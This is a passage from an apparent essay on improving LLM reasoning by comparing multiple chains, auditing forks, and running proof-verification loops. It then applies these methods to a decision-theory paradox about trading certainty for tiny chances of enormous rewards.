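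If the estimate for a whole premise doesn't match the combined estimate for its parts, either could be wrong. The estimates for the parts may be too low because the model lowered each one by a routine amount. But splitting the premise can also reveal an overlooked assumption, in which case the lower combined estimate may be better.

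## What happens when the methods are combined?

A vote over several reasoning chains shows that they disagree but not where, and a step-level verifier has to judge every step, even those on which the chains agree. A model can combine the two methods by comparing the chains first and then checking only the steps where they differ. In mathematics, researchers have also built longer loops in which models write a proof, criticise it and revise it. Both kinds of system usually do better than a vote or a single attempt, but they rely on answer keys or agreed standards that philosophy lacks.

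### Checking the point where chains part

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge several chains into a tree and have a model, the auditor, choose between the branches. The method works as follows:

1. A program cuts each chain into short steps, each ideally containing one claim or calculation.
2. It adds the chains to the tree one at a time. If a step is close enough in meaning to one already at that point in the tree, the two merge. Otherwise the step starts a new branch.
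3. At the first fork, the auditor reads the question, the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the branch with the best facts, logic and fit to the question.
4. The system follows that branch to the next fork and repeats the process until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case the auditor chooses badly.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One chain adds the cheese and pepperoni slices together too early, and another counts Kate as a seventh eater. Both chains read smoothly, but the mistakes are easy to see when the auditor compares the steps where they diverge.

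The auditor can also see how many chains took each branch, which might lead it to follow the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on forks where they knew which branch led to the right answer, and balanced the examples so that a branch's popularity was a poor predictor of correctness. The table shows percentage accuracy with small open models. The first column averages results over four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and the other two each cover one set of factual questions.

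| How the system chose the answer | Four sets | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.3 | 29.8 | 59.9 |
| One judge that read all the chains | 55.9 | 30.5 | 58.5 |
| Tree with an untrained auditor | not reported | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| Tree with a trained auditor | 59.9 | 34.2 | 63.4 |

On the factual questions, the tree raised accuracy by about 2 points over a single judge, and training added about 2 more. Accuracy also fell when the system could not keep several branches open, but changing how it split and compared steps made little difference. On grade-school mathematics, the gain over voting shrank from about 4 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to about half a point with the stronger Qwen2.5-7B.

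The method can't help when every chain is wrong, which was the case for 83% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. When the majority was wrong but some chain was right, the trained auditor found the right answer 65% of the time on grade-school problems, compared with 7% for the single judge.

It is less clear that the tree itself matters. In *Beyond Answer Voting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent conflicting claims from three chains to a larger model that did not see the chains' final answers. Their system revised the winning answer only if the larger model refuted a claim that answer depended on. This raised average accuracy over a plain vote on the same chains by 0.65 points for one small model and 0.41 for another. On a subset of 160 questions, the vote got 116 right, the full method 118, and a version without the graph of claims 117.

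Merged chains can still be useful to a human reader when the system picks the wrong answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a legal question that both voting and the paper's graph method got wrong. The graph showed that the only disagreement was over the direction of one relationship, which a reader could look up in the statute.

### Proofs that models write, check and revise

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for solving International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, prompted as a verifier, then lists errors and gaps, and an optional review removes false alarms from the list. The model revises the proof and the verifier checks it again. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

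The loop solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three models. When the models instead chose the best of 32 separate attempts, they scored only 21% to 38% of the points. Huang and Yang did not measure how much each part of the loop contributed.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score but cite a flaw that isn't there, so they also trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported flaws were real. On the hardest problems, their system starts by generating 64 proofs and checking each 64 times, which takes 4,160 model calls before the first revision. The system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

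A loop like this can settle on a wrong proof. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that each revision removes whatever the verifier flagged, until only mistakes it can't detect remain. The paper cites a test of Huang and Yang's loop on 30 hard problems. In 28 cases the loop's own verifier gave the solution full marks five times, but most of the solutions were completely wrong. One solution that passed all five checks contained a statement that it was incomplete.

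Dang and colleagues' remedy is to identify an unproved claim that a proof depends on and take it out of its context. Some fresh sessions try to prove the claim and others try to prove its negation. If only one side succeeds, the result goes back to the model writing the proof. If the negation is proved, the model has a reason to abandon its approach instead of refining it.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, combined three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Similar loops are now used on research problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the Aletheia agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, solved six of ten problems in the FirstProof benchmark. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community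 Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, tested the Ansatz system on another ten such problems, then removed its parts one at a time. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead added parts to a proof verifier one at a time and tested it on 94 samples.

| Part | Tested by | Result without → with the part |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether reported flaws are real | Shao and colleagues | Quality of the verifier's analyses: 0.85 → 0.96 |
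| Rewarding a verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict | *AdvancedMathBench* | Balanced F1: 66.4 → 69.0 |
| Accepting a proof only if eight checks all pass it | *AdvancedMathBench* | Balanced F1: 79.1 → 82.1 |
| Adding a second model to the verifiers | Moshkov and colleagues | Wrong proofs accepted: 4.5% → 1.1%. Correct proofs rejected: 69% → 81% |
| Using a second model to write some of the proofs, at similar cost | Moshkov and colleagues | Points out of 210: 139 → 159 |
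| Testing claims and their negations in fresh sessions | Dang and colleagues | Score on 30 hard problems: 34.3% → 55% |
| Using a separate verifier instead of self-review | Jiang and colleagues | Problems passed out of ten: 6 → 10 |

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The meta-verifier measured the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 after its feedback had helped train the verifier. In the Ansatz test, a pass mostly meant that the system's own verifier had accepted the proof, and one of the ten passes was for a partial result. Dang and colleagues' comparison is stronger because the version without the extra stage had a generous token budget. However, that version lacked both the extracted claims and the fresh sessions, so we can't tell which helped more.

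The Ansatz test also gives some evidence about fresh critics. Models reviewing their own submissions rejected only three of 831, whereas a fresh verifier rejected 20 of 206 that the models had accepted. The sample was partly targeted, and no expert confirmed that the 20 rejections were right.

A verifier that rejects most correct proofs can still be useful in a loop. Rejected proofs stay in the pool, so rejecting a correct proof usually adds only another round of work, while accepting a bad one can end the search. Dang and colleagues found that their strictest grader matched human marks less often than a milder version (28% against 50%) but worked better in the loop because it passed fewer bad proofs.

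Even strict panels can miss the same errors. At the 2026 IMO, Moshkov and colleagues' verifiers and a separate jury (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) both estimated a total of about 32 points. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders awarded one point each.

### What philosophy lacks

These loops depend on a shared standard of proof. Mathematicians can score proofs to train a verifier, and official graders can identify bad proofs that the verifier accepted. In philosophy, the closest substitute is expert ratings of arguments, but some of those ratings depend on the rater's intuitions.

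Testing a claim and its negation is also less decisive in philosophy than in mathematics, where a proof of either side settles the matter. Fresh sessions arguing for and against a disputed philosophical premise will probably both produce respectable arguments. Dang and colleagues' program labels a pair "ambiguous" when both sides succeed or both fail, and most philosophical disputes would presumably get that label.

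The stopping rule causes trouble too, because good philosophical arguments nearly always face some objection. A loop that revises until the critic finds no objections may never stop, or it may stop because the argument has become too vague to attack. It therefore makes sense to borrow the search for forks and the fresh sessions, but not the automatic verdict.

### An illustration: a tiny chance of an enormous prize

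The case below shows how the stages could fit together. It is an illustration with invented model outputs, not an experiment.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) begins with a ticket that God offers you on your deathbed. In a version with simple numbers, the ticket guarantees one more year of happy life, and you can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 20,000 of them you will almost certainly die tonight, with only about a 1 in 490 million chance of living for 10^20000 years.

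Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- A timid theory allows you to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory denies that "better than" is transitive, so a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement.

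The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended the reckless option, arguing that the ways of avoiding it have severe problems of their own.

**Sampling.** We describe the tickets to a model in 12 separate sessions and ask whether the last ticket is better than the first, worse, equally good or impossible to compare. We also ask for the claims on which the answer depends. The prompt doesn't mention expected value or recklessness, and it doesn't suggest which answer we prefer. Suppose we get these results:

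| Chains | Main reason | Better ticket | Type of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every swap is an improvement, and so is the whole series | Last | Reckless |
| 3 | Extra years add less and less value, up to a limit | First | Timid |
| 2 | Chances below one in a million don't count | First | Timid |
| 2 | Every swap is an improvement, but the series is not | First | Non-transitive |

The first ticket wins the vote by seven to five. But seven chains also accept that every swap is an improvement, and ten accept transitivity. A majority accepts each premise while a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so voting on premises would give the opposite result from voting on answers.

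The chains first disagree about whether every swap is an improvement. Software that compares wording might miss this disagreement, because "every swap is an improvement" and "not every swap is an improvement" differ by only one word. It is safer to have a model list the claims each chain accepts and rejects, then check the list against the chains.

To get a fresh critique of the disputed step, we remove the story and write the step as a general claim: for any chance p and any number of years n, a 0.999p chance of 10n more happy years is better than a p chance of n more happy years. We ask three fresh sessions for the best objection to this claim and three others for the best objection to its negation.

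The critics might notice that the argument depends heavily on the word "any". The claim is attractive for ordinary chances and lifespans, but the argument works only if it holds 20,000 times in a row. Rejecting the claim, however, means that some swap in the series is not an improvement. If chances below one in a million don't count, the first swap we would have to refuse is number 13,809, even though it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only about one in a billion.

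Since these critics don't know where the argument leads, they have to judge the claim on its own merits and can't object to it just because the conclusion is hard to believe. But a hard-to-believe conclusion can be a reason to doubt the claim, so someone still has to reassess the claim with the conclusion in view.

**Deriving the conclusion again.** We give three sessions of another accurate model the description of the tickets and two premises, transitivity and the general claim about swaps. We ask them only how the first and last tickets compare, without telling them what the earlier chains concluded. They should all find that the last ticket is better. A proof assistant could confirm this too.

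This stage can reveal a missing premise. If one of the original chains concluded that you *should* take the last ticket, critiques from the new sessions could show that the premises only establish which ticket is *better*. The conclusion also requires the premise that you should always choose the better prospect.

### What every stage could miss

Suppose all 12 chains assume that a sound general theory must rank these tickets. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects this kind of assumption in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He regards formal decision theory as a tool we may set aside when it leads to paradox or bad results, as it can when values are huge.

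If no chain raises this possibility, every stage could work perfectly and still leave the assumption unexamined. The tree has no fork there, so nobody sends the assumption to a critic. The critics receive a claim that already compares prospects by a general rule, and the sessions that re-derive the conclusion start from premises that do the same.

An extra call can be used to have a model list the assumptions that all the chains share. This may help, but a model with the same training may well miss them too. A philosopher who knows the literature, or an article by someone who rejects the whole approach, is a better source of missing branches.

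### The cost and the result

| Stage | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Sampling chains | 12 |
| Listing claims and finding the fork | 1 |
| Criticising the disputed claim and its negation | 6 |
| Checking whether each objection is sound | 6 |
| Deriving the conclusion again | 3 |
| Looking for shared assumptions | 1 |
| Writing up the result | 1 |
| Total | 30 |

At 5,000 tokens per call, these 30 calls use 150,000 tokens. Moshkov and colleagues' system used about 707 million tokens to find the six proofs it submitted to the IMO. Resampling to measure how much a single sentence affects the answer would add 200 calls, 100 for continuations that include the sentence and 100 for continuations that don't. For most users, reading and checking the output will cost more than producing it.

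The result should be a conditional claim that names its disputed premise:

*If multiplying the prize by ten is always worth a 0.1% relative cut in the chance of winning it, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first. The premise about swaps is disputed. Rejecting it means refusing at least one swap that offers ten times the prize for a tiny loss of probability. A minority of chains rejected transitivity instead.*

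The procedure supports this conditional much better than it supports a verdict on the tickets. Chains that reach different verdicts on the last ticket can still agree on the conditional, because it covers only what follows from the premises. A verdict would have to rest on the seven-to-five vote, which might change with a different wording or model. The conditional also remains useful if someone changes their mind about a premise. For example, a reader who becomes convinced that the value of extra years has an upper limit can reject the premise about swaps without reconsidering the rest of the argument.
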